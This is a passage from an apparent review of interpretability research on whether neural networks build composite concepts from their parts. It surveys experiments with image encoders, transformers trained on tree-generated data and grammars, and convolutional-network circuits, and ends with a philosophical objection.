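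On images, Lovering and Pavlick found that more rounds of erasure made performance worse for every attribute, including those they were trying to keep. They conclude that the test might have failed because of the encoder's representations or the erasure method, and that they can't determine which from their experiment.

A fairer comparison with the masked boards would require editing an attribute midway through the encoder, at every position that carries it, and then running the later layers. Ferry and colleagues found that in the board networks, early edits to one of an object's tokens had much less effect than edits to all of them at once, probably because later attention layers restored the edited token from the others.

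### Whether errors carry over from attributes to classes

Lovering and Pavlick also tested the hierarchical hypothesis's predictions about order and errors without editing the encoders. At each layer, they trained a detector for each of the three attributes and a separate classifier for the class, then compared the classifier's predictions with the class implied by the three detectors together.

Overall, the results fit the hypothesis. Classes became readable only after their attributes, and for most encoders the class classifier was about as accurate as the combined detectors. It was often slightly better, especially in the encoders trained from scratch, which suggests that it used information the detectors did not capture.

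The results gave less support to the prediction that individual mistakes carry over. The researchers measured agreement between the class classifier and the combined detectors with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two answers are independent and 1 when one determines the other. The score stayed low until the final layer, except possibly in the CLIP vision transformer. At most layers, the two were about equally accurate but wrong on different images.

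Lovering and Pavlick call the mismatch inconclusive, because it could also arise if the class classifier and the combined detectors were both guessing. The high agreement at the final layer is not much more informative, because if each is right on 98% of images, they must agree on at least 96%, even if they are never wrong on the same image.

The scores also can't show that the encoder computes the class from the attributes. The researchers trained both sets of classifiers themselves, on the activations of the same layer, and neither set feeds into the other. The pretrained encoders don't output these classes. Even perfect agreement would show only that the two sets use the same information.

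A more informative measure would use only the images where a detector is wrong. If the class classifier mislabeled 10% of daxes and spread its mistakes evenly over the other 17 classes, it would label a dax as a blick about 0.6% of the time. If that rate rose to 30% on images where the shape detector misclassified the oval as a rectangle, the errors would clearly be related. To rule out a shared cause, such as an oval that looks angular, an experimenter would have to create the error inside the network by swapping "oval" for "rectangle" at one layer and checking the class at a later one.

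### Attributes are not quite parts

Even a clear result on these classes would apply only partly to cars and wheels, because a wheel is a piece of the photograph, whereas "horizontal" describes how the whole group of shapes is arranged.

The classes also don't depend on how their attributes are arranged. "Oval and horizontal" means the same as "horizontal and oval", whereas wheels and a frame make a bicycle only if they are arranged correctly. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their composites are simple conjunctions and leave out structures in which order matters. As in the four-input networks, a linear classifier can recognise such a conjunction even if the encoder never builds it in a separate step.

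### Searching the weights for the steps of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the parts of a computation in the weights instead of the activations. They trained networks on rules with two conditions, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". Given four images, three of which followed the rule, the network had to pick the one that didn't.

The researchers then froze the network and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. They trained the mask so that the remaining subnetwork could judge "inside" while ignoring "touching", and penalised it for keeping many weights. They tested the subnetwork, and also the original network with that subnetwork deleted, on puzzles where the odd image broke only one of the two conditions. If the network handles the conditions separately, the results should look like this:

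| What remains | Odd image is not inside | Odd image is not touching |
|---|---|---|
| The "inside" subnetwork | Succeeds | Fails |
| Everything except that subnetwork | Fails | Succeeds |

Lepori and colleagues call this property structural compositionality. They contrast it with a network that has learned a single template for the conjunction, where deleting the subnetwork should reduce performance equally in both conditions.

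The researchers tested two sizes of ResNet on three rules, which paired "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. Nearly all the networks solved more than 99% of the puzzles. The researchers left out vision transformers because they never reached 90%.

The subnetworks did better on their own condition in every case, but this is weak evidence because masks trained on networks with random weights produced similar subnetworks, so the mask can create the ability. Deleting a subnetwork is more informative. In the random ResNets, deletion reduced accuracy on both conditions to chance, while in some of the trained networks it mainly reduced accuracy on one.

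Deletion caused this selective damage in only five of the 12 combinations of network size, rule and condition (significant at the 5% level). The clearest case was the smaller ResNet on "inside" and number, where both conditions appeared to have their own weights. On touching and number, only touching appeared to have its own. On "inside" and touching, this ResNet's results did not differ significantly from those of random networks.

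The researchers also compared the masks directly in one network trained on "inside" and number. Three separately trained masks for "inside" overlapped by 96% to 99% in each layer, while those for number overlapped by 13% to 52%. The "inside" masks overlapped with the number masks by 3% to 12% in the main part of the network and by more in its last two layers.

The comparison with random networks may somewhat favor the trained ones. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that gave the most selective damage on validation data. They reused those settings on the random networks instead of searching again.

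This study addresses the question more directly than the attribute detectors do, because it measures the network's own output on the composite task. But a network with separate mechanisms for two conditions need not combine them into a representation of the whole. It can find the odd image by detecting that one image differs from the other three in some respect, without representing "inside and touching". Deleting weights can also remove the raw information a condition depends on, along with the mechanism that computes whether the condition holds. The results therefore support the existence of separate mechanisms for the parts in some networks, but not the claim that those networks build the whole from the parts.

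### Objects first, comparisons afterwards

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used a task that does require a further step. They trained vision transformers to compare objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the simpler task, the network decides whether two objects match in both shape and colour. In the harder one, it sees two pairs and decides whether they have the same relation, so the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. This is an image version of the four-shape task that Geiger and colleagues used to test alignments. The parts are the judgements about each pair, and no linear rule can compute the final answer from them.

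Most of the transformers were pretrained, and the researchers trained them further on 6,400 images per task. On new images of the harder task, the CLIP model reached 98.3%. DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels on 142 million images, reached 98.2%.

The attention patterns suggested an order of processing. In the CLIP model, whose 12 layers the researchers number from 0, patches attended most to other patches of the same object at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 5, and attention to the other pair peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the attention within objects the perceptual stage and the later attention between objects and pairs the relational stage. They also edited the activations to study more than the order of processing.

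They first used distributed alignment search to find separate sets of directions for shape and colour. Replacing one object's colour with that of an object in another image could change the answer from "different" to "same". These swaps worked in the early layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 onward, by which point the network had begun comparing the objects. Swaps also failed when the colour came from the wrong object in the other image, so the directions seem to describe individual objects.

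The researchers then gave both objects the same artificial colour. The comparison worked well in early layers when they made the colour by adding two real colour representations, less well when they averaged two, and not at all when they used random vectors. The network had therefore learned more than a list of known objects, but its comparison did not extend to arbitrary inputs.

The most relevant edit changed the model's judgement of whether a pair matched. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe could decode "same" or "different" for each pair almost perfectly. The researchers added the probe's "different" direction to the patches of matching pairs. At layer 5, this reliably changed the final answer as if the pairs no longer matched. In deeper layers the edit stopped working, although the probe could still decode the judgement. Adding the direction for a pair's actual relation had little effect.

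Turning this pair into a non-matching one should change the final answer from "same" to "different" if the other pair matches, and from "different" to "same" if it doesn't. If the direction simply pushed the answer towards "different", it would fail in the second case, so the later layers must be combining the edited judgement with the one about the other pair.

This test is the best evidence in these image studies that a network computes a composite from its parts. Unlike the erasure test on the 18 classes, it leaves several layers between the edit and the answer. The edit also targeted only the judgement, so a flat network that worked from the original shapes and colours should have kept its answer. But the researchers don't appear to have checked that the edit left those shapes and colours intact, and they ran no sufficiency test. They measured the effect by counting changed answers, which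 can miss a smaller contribution from a direct route.

Not every successful network worked this way. MAE, a model pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches of images, reached 93.4% on the harder task, but the edit was much less effective in it and its attention showed no clear separation between the two stages. Having both stages also doesn't guarantee success on new images. On realistic scenes of 3D objects, DINOv2 showed both stages in the simpler task but scored 48%, about the same as guessing, while CLIP scored 93.9%.

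Lepori and colleagues also tried to create the stages by changing how they trained a network. Without pretraining, a vision transformer scored 50.1% on the harder task, which is chance level. They added one training objective that separated shape from colour, and another that encouraged attention within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs. The first raised accuracy only to 54.4% and the second left it at 50.1%, but together they raised it to 94.1%. With both objectives, the network scored 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour it had not seen in training. Representing parts before combining them can make a composite much easier to learn, though MAE learned the same task without clear stages.

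## Data generated from trees: theory and trained transformers

The benefit of detecting parts first depends largely on how many forms each part can take. Suppose a whole has m parts, and each part is present when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Each part then has two forms, 01 and 10, so the whole has 2^m forms.

One flat scheme gives every arrangement its own detector. Each detector adds up the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, subtracts m − 1, where m is the number of bits that should be 1, and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 on its own arrangement and 0 on every other input. With 10 parts, this scheme needs 1,024 detectors.

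A hierarchical network needs only two ReLU units per part and one unit to combine them. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two bits of part i:

- partᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − yᵢ) + ReLU(yᵢ − xᵢ)
- whole = ReLU(part₁ + … + partₘ − (m − 1))

That makes 2m + 1 units, or 21 for 10 parts. If each part had r forms, the flat scheme would need r^m detectors, while a network with one detector per form would need only about rm. If each part had a single form, one flat detector would be enough, and detecting the parts first would not save any units.

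The figure of 1,024 is the cost of one flat scheme, not a lower bound on all of them. A much smaller flat network starts from the sum

S = (x₁ + y₁) + 3(x₂ + y₂) + 9(x₃ + y₃) + …

Each bracket is 0, 1 or 2, so S behaves like a number written in base 3. It equals T = 1 + 3 + 9 + … only when every bracket is exactly 1. The expression

ReLU(S − T + 1) − 2·ReLU(S − T) + ReLU(S − T − 1)

is 1 when S = T and 0 for every other whole number. Three hidden units can therefore recognise the whole, and none of them detects a part. The catch is precision. With 10 parts the largest weight is 19,683, and an error of about 0.005% in it makes the network miss the whole. It seems unlikely that training would find such weights, so we also need to ask what a network can learn from a limited number of examples.

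### How much data a hierarchy needs

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied this question with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks. A program generates each input from its class label through L levels of production rules. Each rule replaces one symbol with a group of s symbols from the level below. The program draws r rules (m in the paper) for each symbol at random when it creates the task, then picks one of them each time the symbol comes up. The r groups that can replace a symbol are interchangeable, and the researchers call them synonyms. No group can come from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label.

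For example, a tree could have three levels, eight classes and eight symbols per level, with each symbol expanding into any of eight synonymous pairs. The label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight, which gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A hierarchical network could work backwards by replacing each pair with the symbol it came from, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four, then two, then the label.

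Deep networks needed about n_c · r^L training examples, where n_c is the number of classes. For the task above, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Networks with only two layers needed a number proportional to the total number of possible inputs, which is

n_c · r^((d − 1)/(s − 1)),

where d = s^L is the length of the input. This total grows exponentially with d, whereas the deep networks' requirement grows only as a power of d. The researchers used an easier criterion for the two-layer networks, whose error only had to fall to 70% of the error from guessing. For the deep networks it had to fall to 10%. But the two-layer result comes from trees with just two levels.

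The formula for deep networks follows from what a learner can infer by counting. Because the rules are random, each group of symbols is a little more common in some classes than in others. Synonymous groups come from the same symbol, so within any given class they are as common as each other. A learner can therefore find synonyms by comparing these frequencies.

Suppose each level has v symbols, so there are rv possible groups at the bottom. For one class and one place in the input, L successive choices among r rules give r^L routes from the class to a group, or r^L/(rv) per group on average. The signal is the relative difference between groups in their number of routes, which is about 1/√(r^L/(rv)). Among P training examples, about P/(n_c·r·v) have a given class and a given group in that place, so the sampling noise is about 1/√(P/(n_c·r·v)). The noise falls to the size of the signal when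 P = n_c · r^L.

To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task in which every group is equally common in every class. The hierarchical solution still existed and the convolutional networks' structure matched it, but their error stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. We could change the 10-part example in the same way by asking whether an odd number of parts is present, because no pair of bits would then be more common with one answer than with the other.

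### What happens to the synonyms inside the network

Cagnetta and colleagues also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the distance between the activations for two unrelated inputs. In trained convolutional networks, swapping the lowest-level synonyms had little effect from the second layer onward, swapping those one level up had little effect from the third, and so on. The networks became insensitive to these swaps at the same training set size at which they learned the task.

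This is better evidence for the hierarchical hypothesis than a successful probe. If each layer reads only the previous one, and the second layer responds almost identically to all the synonyms of a symbol, the later layers receive little information beyond the symbol itself. Since the network still computes the whole after discarding the raw form of the part, the symbol is in effect sufficient for that computation.

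But the design of the convolutional networks helped them somewhat, because it combines neighbouring symbols first. The argument is also weaker for transformers, because the residual stream can carry the raw symbols past the layer that identifies them.

The researchers suggest that the formula also gives sensible estimates for photographs. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts that a network needs roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The check is loose because they chose the number of synonyms instead of measuring it, and the prediction varies by a factor of 27 across their range.

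### How many layers a two-level concept needs

A different kind of theory concerns what a network of a given depth can recognise if its weights can take any values. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, consider concepts arranged in a tree. For example, a human has a head and a body, and a head has eyes and a mouth. Each concept has the same number of children, no child belongs to two concepts, and one neuron stands for each concept. A neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

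The network also has to tolerate missing pieces. Suppose a concept has 10 children with 10 leaves each. Its neuron must fire if at least 80% of the children are present, where a child counts as present if at least 80% of its leaves are. It must stay silent if the concept fails the same test with 51% in place of 80%. Now compare two inputs:

- Eight children have eight leaves each, which makes 64 leaves. The neuron must fire.
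- Five children have all 10 leaves and the other five have five each, which makes 75 leaves. The neuron must stay silent, because only five children pass the 51% test.

A neuron connected directly to the leaves can only add up the weights of the active ones. If all weights are equal, the sum is larger for the second input, where the neuron must stay silent, than for the first, where it must fire, so no firing threshold works. Unequal weights don't help, because we can choose the lightest leaves for the first input and the heaviest for the second. Let b be the upper threshold and a the largest share of children that still falls below the lower one. The first input then carries at most b² of the total weight, and the second at least 2a − a². Recognition is therefore impossible whenever b² ≤ 2a − a². Here b = 0.8 and a = 0.5, which gives 0.64 for the first input and 0.75 for the second.

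Given these requirements, a concept with two levels needs at least two layers of neurons above the input. The theorem covers only two-level concepts, and Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn's version for deeper trees needs an assumption they consider too strong. They relax other restrictions in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts II* (2023), which allows children to belong to more than one concept, as a corner board belongs to two sides of a house. The paper also adds connections from wholes back to their parts, so that recognising a dog can help the network detect a partly hidden leg.

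The theorem provides little evidence for or against the flat hypothesis, because a flat computation can have more than one layer. For example, a first layer could detect whole arrangements of leaves and a second could combine those detectors, without any neuron representing a child node.

Results about size, data and depth show only what a network can do, or what it would be efficient to do, so we need experiments to find out what a particular network does after training. Data generated from trees makes these experiments easier because the experimenter knows every hidden symbol and can calculate the best possible answer.

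### Exact inference on a small tree

The standard way to calculate that answer is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree. Take a tree with two symbols and these rules:

- A becomes AA 90% of the time and AB 10% of the time.
- B becomes BB 60% of the time and BA 40% of the time.

The root produces a left and a right symbol, and each produces two leaves. Suppose the leaves are A, A, ?, B, and we want to find the missing one.

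1. Going up from the left pair, only A can produce AA, so the left symbol is A.
2. Going up from the right pair, a final B has a 10% chance if the right symbol is A and a 60% chance if it is B.
3. At the root, only A can produce a left symbol of A, so the root is A.
4. Going down, a root of A gives a right symbol of A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time.
5. Combining the two sources of evidence about the right symbol gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. The right symbol is therefore A with probability 0.09/0.15, or 60%.

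The missing leaf always matches the right symbol under these rules, so it is also A with probability 60%. Belief propagation is hierarchical in the sense we are interested in, because evidence from the leaves reaches the answer only through the hidden symbols.

We can also calculate the missing leaf's probabilities as if the leaves were independent given the root. The visible B next to the gap would then add no new information, and the missing leaf would be A with probability 90%. A is the most likely leaf in both calculations, so we need the probabilities rather than accuracy to distinguish them on this input.

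### Transformers trained on filtered trees

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an experiment in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. Their trees have four levels of branching, 16 leaves and four symbols. A filter parameter, k, sets how much of the structure is removed. At k = 0 the tree is complete. At higher values, the program draws the symbols k levels below the root independently of one another given the root, while keeping each symbol's individual probabilities the same. Below that level, the tree grows as usual. At k = 3, only neighbouring pairs of leaves share an ancestor other than the root, and at k = 4 each leaf depends only on the root.

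Each value of k has its own version of belief propagation, so the researchers could check which version a transformer's answers resembled. They trained four-layer transformers either to predict the root or to fill in one hidden leaf. The main experiments used training sets of about 131,000 or 262,000 sequences, out of about 4.3 billion possible sequences.

With enough data, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on both tasks. Those trained to predict the root on filtered trees also matched the version of belief propagation for filtered trees when tested on complete trees, where that version is no longer the best method. They had apparently learned assumptions that hold for the filtered data but cause errors on other data.

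Both the accuracy and the probabilities matched, even though the networks were trained only on the correct symbols, not their probabilities. For hidden leaves, the match was close on sequences from the tree and less close on sequences of uniformly random symbols.

During training on complete trees, the transformers' probabilities first resembled those of the most heavily filtered version, then those of progressively less filtered versions, until they matched full inference. When the task was to fill in a leaf, accuracy changed in clear steps as the network learned correlations over increasingly long distances.

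This shows the order in which the networks learned, but a network that learned about pairs before groups of four might still compute the groups directly from the leaves once trained.

To study the order of computation, the researchers trained probes on each layer of a network that filled in hidden leaves. Each probe used the activations at a single leaf to predict one of that leaf's ancestors. First-layer probes could predict the parent, second-layer probes could also predict the grandparent, and so on, with accuracy falling for ancestors further up. Attention also widened from layer to layer, from neighbouring leaves to larger blocks.

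These probes had a hidden layer of their own, so they might have computed the ancestors themselves instead of reading them from the networks. To check, the researchers also used sequences from complete trees to probe networks trained on filtered trees. The probes could recover ancestors only up to the level where the filter began. The higher ancestors existed in these sequences, but the networks had not gathered the information needed to identify them.

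That control does not rule out a flat representation in which each layer only collects the raw symbols from a larger block of leaves. Probes would then find the ancestors in the same order, provided they could learn which groups of leaf symbols belong to which ancestor. This is feasible for the lower levels, because there are only 16 possible pairs and 256 possible groups of four.

### Whether the right answer requires the intermediate steps

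A network that gives the same probabilities as belief propagation may compute them by different steps. In the small tree, we can get the 60% by comparing the two ways to complete the sequence, without considering the right symbol's probability. A root of A produces AAAB 8.1% of the time and AABB 5.4% of the time, so the missing leaf is A with probability 8.1/13.5, or 60%. A network that stored the frequencies of all 16 sequences would always agree with belief propagation without representing any hidden symbols.

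With 16 leaves, such a table would need billions of entries, so the trained transformers can't be using one. This rules out only the crudest flat scheme, just as the need for 1,024 detectors didn't rule out the three-unit network. The tests on unfamiliar data also exclude shortcuts that work only on the training distribution. But two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as the four-input networks did.

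Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the transformers did not need one layer for each level of the tree. On the root task, networks with fewer than four layers could reach the best possible accuracy, and a three-layer network needed about as much data as a four-layer one. Only the single-layer network needed far more data. This is compatible with the hierarchical hypothesis, because one transformer layer performs several steps of computation and might handle more than one level.

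They also worked out by hand how a four-layer transformer could carry out belief propagation. The usual algorithm goes up four levels and then down four, but their design does both at once by storing extra quantities at each leaf. It needs vectors of 28 numbers, and the trained networks had 128 available. The design proves that the architecture can run the algorithm. The researchers say that they chose some parts of it for interpretability and that it is not an exact account of what the trained networks compute.

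To get the missing evidence, an experimenter could change the representation of one pair's parent from A to B after the first layer, leave the raw leaves intact, and check whether predictions elsewhere in the tree change to those belief propagation gives for a parent of B. The study did not include such an intervention. Its evidence from predictions, attention patterns and probes makes a hierarchical computation plausible, but the masked-board experiment tested that claim more directly.

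### Grammars that hide where the parts begin and end

In a fixed tree, the position of a leaf shows which other leaves it belongs with. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this cue by using context-free grammars whose rules replace a symbol with either two or three others. Their main grammars have seven levels, three visible symbols and strings of up to 729 symbols. A short stretch of a string could come from many different hidden symbols, so a reader often needs distant context to tell where one part ends and the next begins.

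The researchers trained GPT-2, an early large language model, to predict the next symbol in these strings. It learned to complete them correctly most of the time. They then trained linear probes on the last layer's activations from the whole string to predict the hidden symbols above each position. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent on the hardest of the main grammars. Level 6 is just above the visible symbols, and level 2 is just below the root.

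| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2, with rotary position encoding | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2, with fixed averages for attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

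Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that GPT models encode the hidden symbols almost perfectly. This is true for the easier grammars, where most accuracies are above 99%, but on the hardest grammar the original GPT design loses accuracy near the root. At level 2, an untrained network already reaches 68.6%, so DeBERTa's 77.5% is only 8.9 points above that baseline.

DeBERTa learns by filling in masked symbols instead of predicting the next one. The researchers suggest that it can usually guess a missing symbol from the 20 or so around it, so learning the upper levels would help it little. Similarly, composites appeared on the masked boards only when patch masking made them useful. However, the transformers that filled in leaves on the fixed trees did represent the upper levels. Those trees had only 16 leaves, though, so even the most distant correlations were close by.

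The usual method for analysing such a string is dynamic programming, which records which hidden symbols could have produced each short stretch, then uses these records to work out longer stretches. Allen-Zhu and Li found two signs of something similar in GPT-2. A probe could read a part's hidden symbol from the activations at the part's last position and its immediate neighbours. Attention also tended to run from the end of one part to the end of the nearest adjacent part, where a network would have to attend to join the two stretches.

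They call the model's method "dynamic programming-like" and note that the algorithm can be implemented in so many ways that it is hard to tell which one a transformer follows. This claim is more cautious than saying that the network builds each hidden symbol from the ones below it.

The attention patterns also call for caution, because a network can represent the hidden symbols without attending selectively to the ends of parts. In the network in the third row of the table, each attention head takes a fixed average over a window of earlier positions, whatever the symbols there are. Probes still recovered the hidden symbols about as well as from any other version, and better than from the original GPT-2 at every level above the sixth. Selective attention to the ends of parts may still help, because networks with relative position encoding and ordinary attention matched the grammar's probabilities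 more closely than the fixed-average network did on most of the harder grammars.

### Phrases that look the same in every sentence

In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for tree-like computation without assuming which tree a network uses. If a network builds a sentence from the bottom up, its vector for a phrase such as "red apples" should depend only on the words in the phrase. They computed each phrase's vector twice, once with the whole sentence visible and once with attention to the surrounding words blocked after a chosen layer. They then measured the distance between the two vectors and searched for the tree whose phrases had the smallest total distance. A network's score is how much smaller this total is than the average total for random trees.

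The researchers trained eight transformer encoders, with two to six layers, on three datasets. For two of the datasets, the task was to produce a formal representation of a sentence's meaning, and for the third, it was to compute the result of nested operations on lists. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. On two datasets, the trees also moved closer to the correct syntax. As a further check, they disturbed one word and measured the effect on another at a fixed distance. In six encoders, the effect was larger when both words belonged to the same phrase of the network's tree.

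More tree-like networks also tended to do better on unfamiliar combinations of words. On two datasets, the tree score predicted this performance better than accuracy on ordinary test sentences did. But when the researchers trained encoders to fill in masked words on the same small datasets, none learned trees close to the correct syntax.

Murty and colleagues chose the layer at which blocking begins by checking which choice gave trees closest to the correct ones, so the comparison with correct syntax isn't entirely independent of those correct trees. The blocked vectors are completely free of context only if blocking starts at the first layer.

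They also state that their method describes the network's function and not how information moves through it. This matters for the hierarchical hypothesis because a network can give a phrase the same vector in every sentence without building it from smaller phrases. It might compute "the red apples" directly from the three words, and compute "red apples" separately. Their theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that a tree-structured network can approximate the transformer to within the measured distance, but the proof allows that network to be large enough to reproduce any set of phrase vectors. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem, that a flexible enough map could align a network with almost any program.

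### From fixed trees towards natural data

Recent theory has begun to relax the assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends the theory to languages in which the network has to find the tree, although every visible symbol is still at the same depth. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) proposes hierarchical n-gram models, which combine a tree with the statistics of short runs of symbols, as controlled approximations of language.

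How deep networks construct representations at several scales is still unknown. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that relies heavily on the Random Hierarchy Model, calls this a critical open problem. It also points out that the same input can fit more than one tree in natural data, a difficulty the model leaves out. A network would probably need the wider context to decide which parts are present.

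## Image classifiers trained on photographs: connections between layers and rearranged parts

Nobody has written down production rules for photographs, so researchers who study networks trained on them have to guess which parts to look for. By examining the weights, they have found units that detect cars by combining signals from wheel and window detectors. By cutting up or repainting the images, they have also found that many networks hardly depend on where the wheels are. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings could be true of the same network, because it could combine the parts of a car without depending on their arrangement.

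### A car detector and the weights that feed it

The best-known example found by examining a network's weights comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so each unit detects the same pattern everywhere. *Zoom In* describes a unit in one of the later middle layers that responds to cars and receives positive weights from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The car unit responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and to wheels at the bottom.

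Each pair of connected units has its own small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. In a toy version with only two positions, the car unit could be

car = ReLU(window_top − window_bottom + wheel_bottom − wheel_top − 1).

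An upright car gives ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. An upside-down car gives ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0, and a house with windows but no wheels also gives 0. Weights like these would show that the unit combines parts and that their arrangement matters.

InceptionV1 has an advantage over a transformer here because it has no residual stream. Each unit takes input only from the previous layer, so raw pixels can't skip that layer to reach the car unit. A flat route would have to pass through other units in that layer, such as ones that respond to grey road or to the outline of the whole vehicle.

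A list of the largest weights can be misleading because many small weights can add up to more. Suppose the window, body and wheel units each add 2 to the car unit's input on a typical photograph, and 300 other units add 0.03 each. The parts supply only 6 of the total 15, or 40%, although each contributes far more than any other unit. Even for the curve detectors they understand best, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't know. Their grids of weights are also approximate. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate layer, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, which leaves out the ReLU between them.

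The same article describes units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which feed into later units for heads facing either way. A footnote adds that parts of the head also influence the later units through paths that bypass the left and right stage. The circuit is therefore mixed with respect to left-facing and right-facing heads.

### How much support each label has

Calling a weight "wheel to car" assumes that one unit detects wheels and the other detects cars. Olah likewise says in his slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that we can understand the weights only if we understand the units they connect.

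Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. They generated images that made the units fire, looked at the photographs that activated them most, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see whether the detector for the next angle fired instead. They also examined the units' incoming weights, checked which later units used their output, and rebuilt the detectors with weights set by hand. *Curve Circuits*, a later article by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), is entirely about these units.

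The article presents much less evidence for the car unit. Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. We could test our understanding of the car unit by moving its wheel weights from the bottom of the grid to the top. The unit should then respond most strongly to cars with wheels on the roof.

Many units also respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we can't tell from the weight which of these the network uses.

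This problem also affects the car detector. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than using another dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. Deleting a "dog" unit could therefore damage the recognition of cars, and the car circuit describes only one stage of the computation. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate such mixtures.

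### How many units respond to parts

A single car circuit doesn't show how common such circuits are. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted parts rather than examining one circuit. Their main network was AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, which other researchers had trained further to detect objects. The photographs came with boxes marking 105 kinds of part from 16 kinds of object, such as horse torsos and bicycle wheels.

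The researchers treated each filter as a part detector and made detection easier in several ways. They used photographs from the network's own training set, cropped to the area around the right object. They trained a regression to turn the filter's response into a box of the right size and position, and used an algorithm to choose the best combination of filters for each part. They then measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most examples of a part with few false alarms.

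Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed the 30% threshold. Horse torsos reached 72.3%, but horse ears reached only 6.6% and people's feet 2.6%. The parts that scored well were mostly large or especially useful for recognising the object. When false alarms were ignored, 71 parts were found at least half the time.

The researchers also asked people to look at the images that most strongly activated each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer. For a given kind of object, on average 7% of the filters consistently responded to a part. Most filters responded to nothing that people could name. One filter responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats.

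However, the part filters mattered more than one would expect from their number. When the researchers switched off one filter at a time, only about nine of the 256 clearly affected the score for a given class, and 40% of those responded to parts. The average class score was 69.2. It fell by 48.6 points when all nine were switched off together, and by 28.8 points when the other 247 or so were switched off instead.

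This comes closer to testing necessity than counting filters does, but the nine filters also included some for fragments of parts, groups of parts and backgrounds, so we can't attribute the whole drop to parts. The two drops add up to 77.4, more than the original score, which suggests that the class score depends on combinations of filters from both groups. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out parts in the photographs. This shows which regions matter, but it can't separate the two hypotheses, because it removes the raw pixels along with the part.

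AlexNet is now mainly of historical interest, and the exact counts may not hold for newer networks, but comparing two versions of it is still useful. Parts were harder to find in the version trained to recognise scenes, where the average precision in the last convolutional layer was 18.1%, than in the version trained on objects, where it was 24.2%. As with the masked boards, what a network represents seems to depend on what helps it perform its task.

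### Duede's objection

The philosopher Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that nobody has justified the claim that networks compose meaningful concepts into more abstract ones. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal pattern that affects behaviour, and he thinks networks trivially have these. In the relational sense, elements of a model correspond to things in the world. He rejects three arguments that a network's layers hold concepts in the relational sense.

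1. **Networks resemble the visual cortex, which builds objects from edges.** Duede replies that this assumes what it needs to show. The cortex also sends far more information backwards than forwards, and the standard image networks have nothing like this.
2. **Heat maps show networks using parts.** These maps colour the regions that most affect a network's answer, such as an eagle's beak, eyes and white head. But a map can't show whether the network detects a beak or just strong contrast. It can also miss units that matter because they are inactive.
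3. **Each layer applies a function to the output of the previous one.** Duede points out that composing functions is not the same as composing meanings.

His third reply is correct. For example, both four-input networks are compositions of functions, but only one builds the whole from its parts. His second reply is a good reason to distrust claims based on heat maps alone. It also applies to pictures of what excites a unit, since several descriptions can fit the same picture.

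The best answer to Duede is that the hierarchical hypothesis can be supported without any of these three arguments. It needs only the functional sense that he grants and a causal path from part to whole. Weights and edits provide evidence about that path that a heat map can't. For instance, a negative weight shows exactly how one unit's inactivity can help another unit fire.

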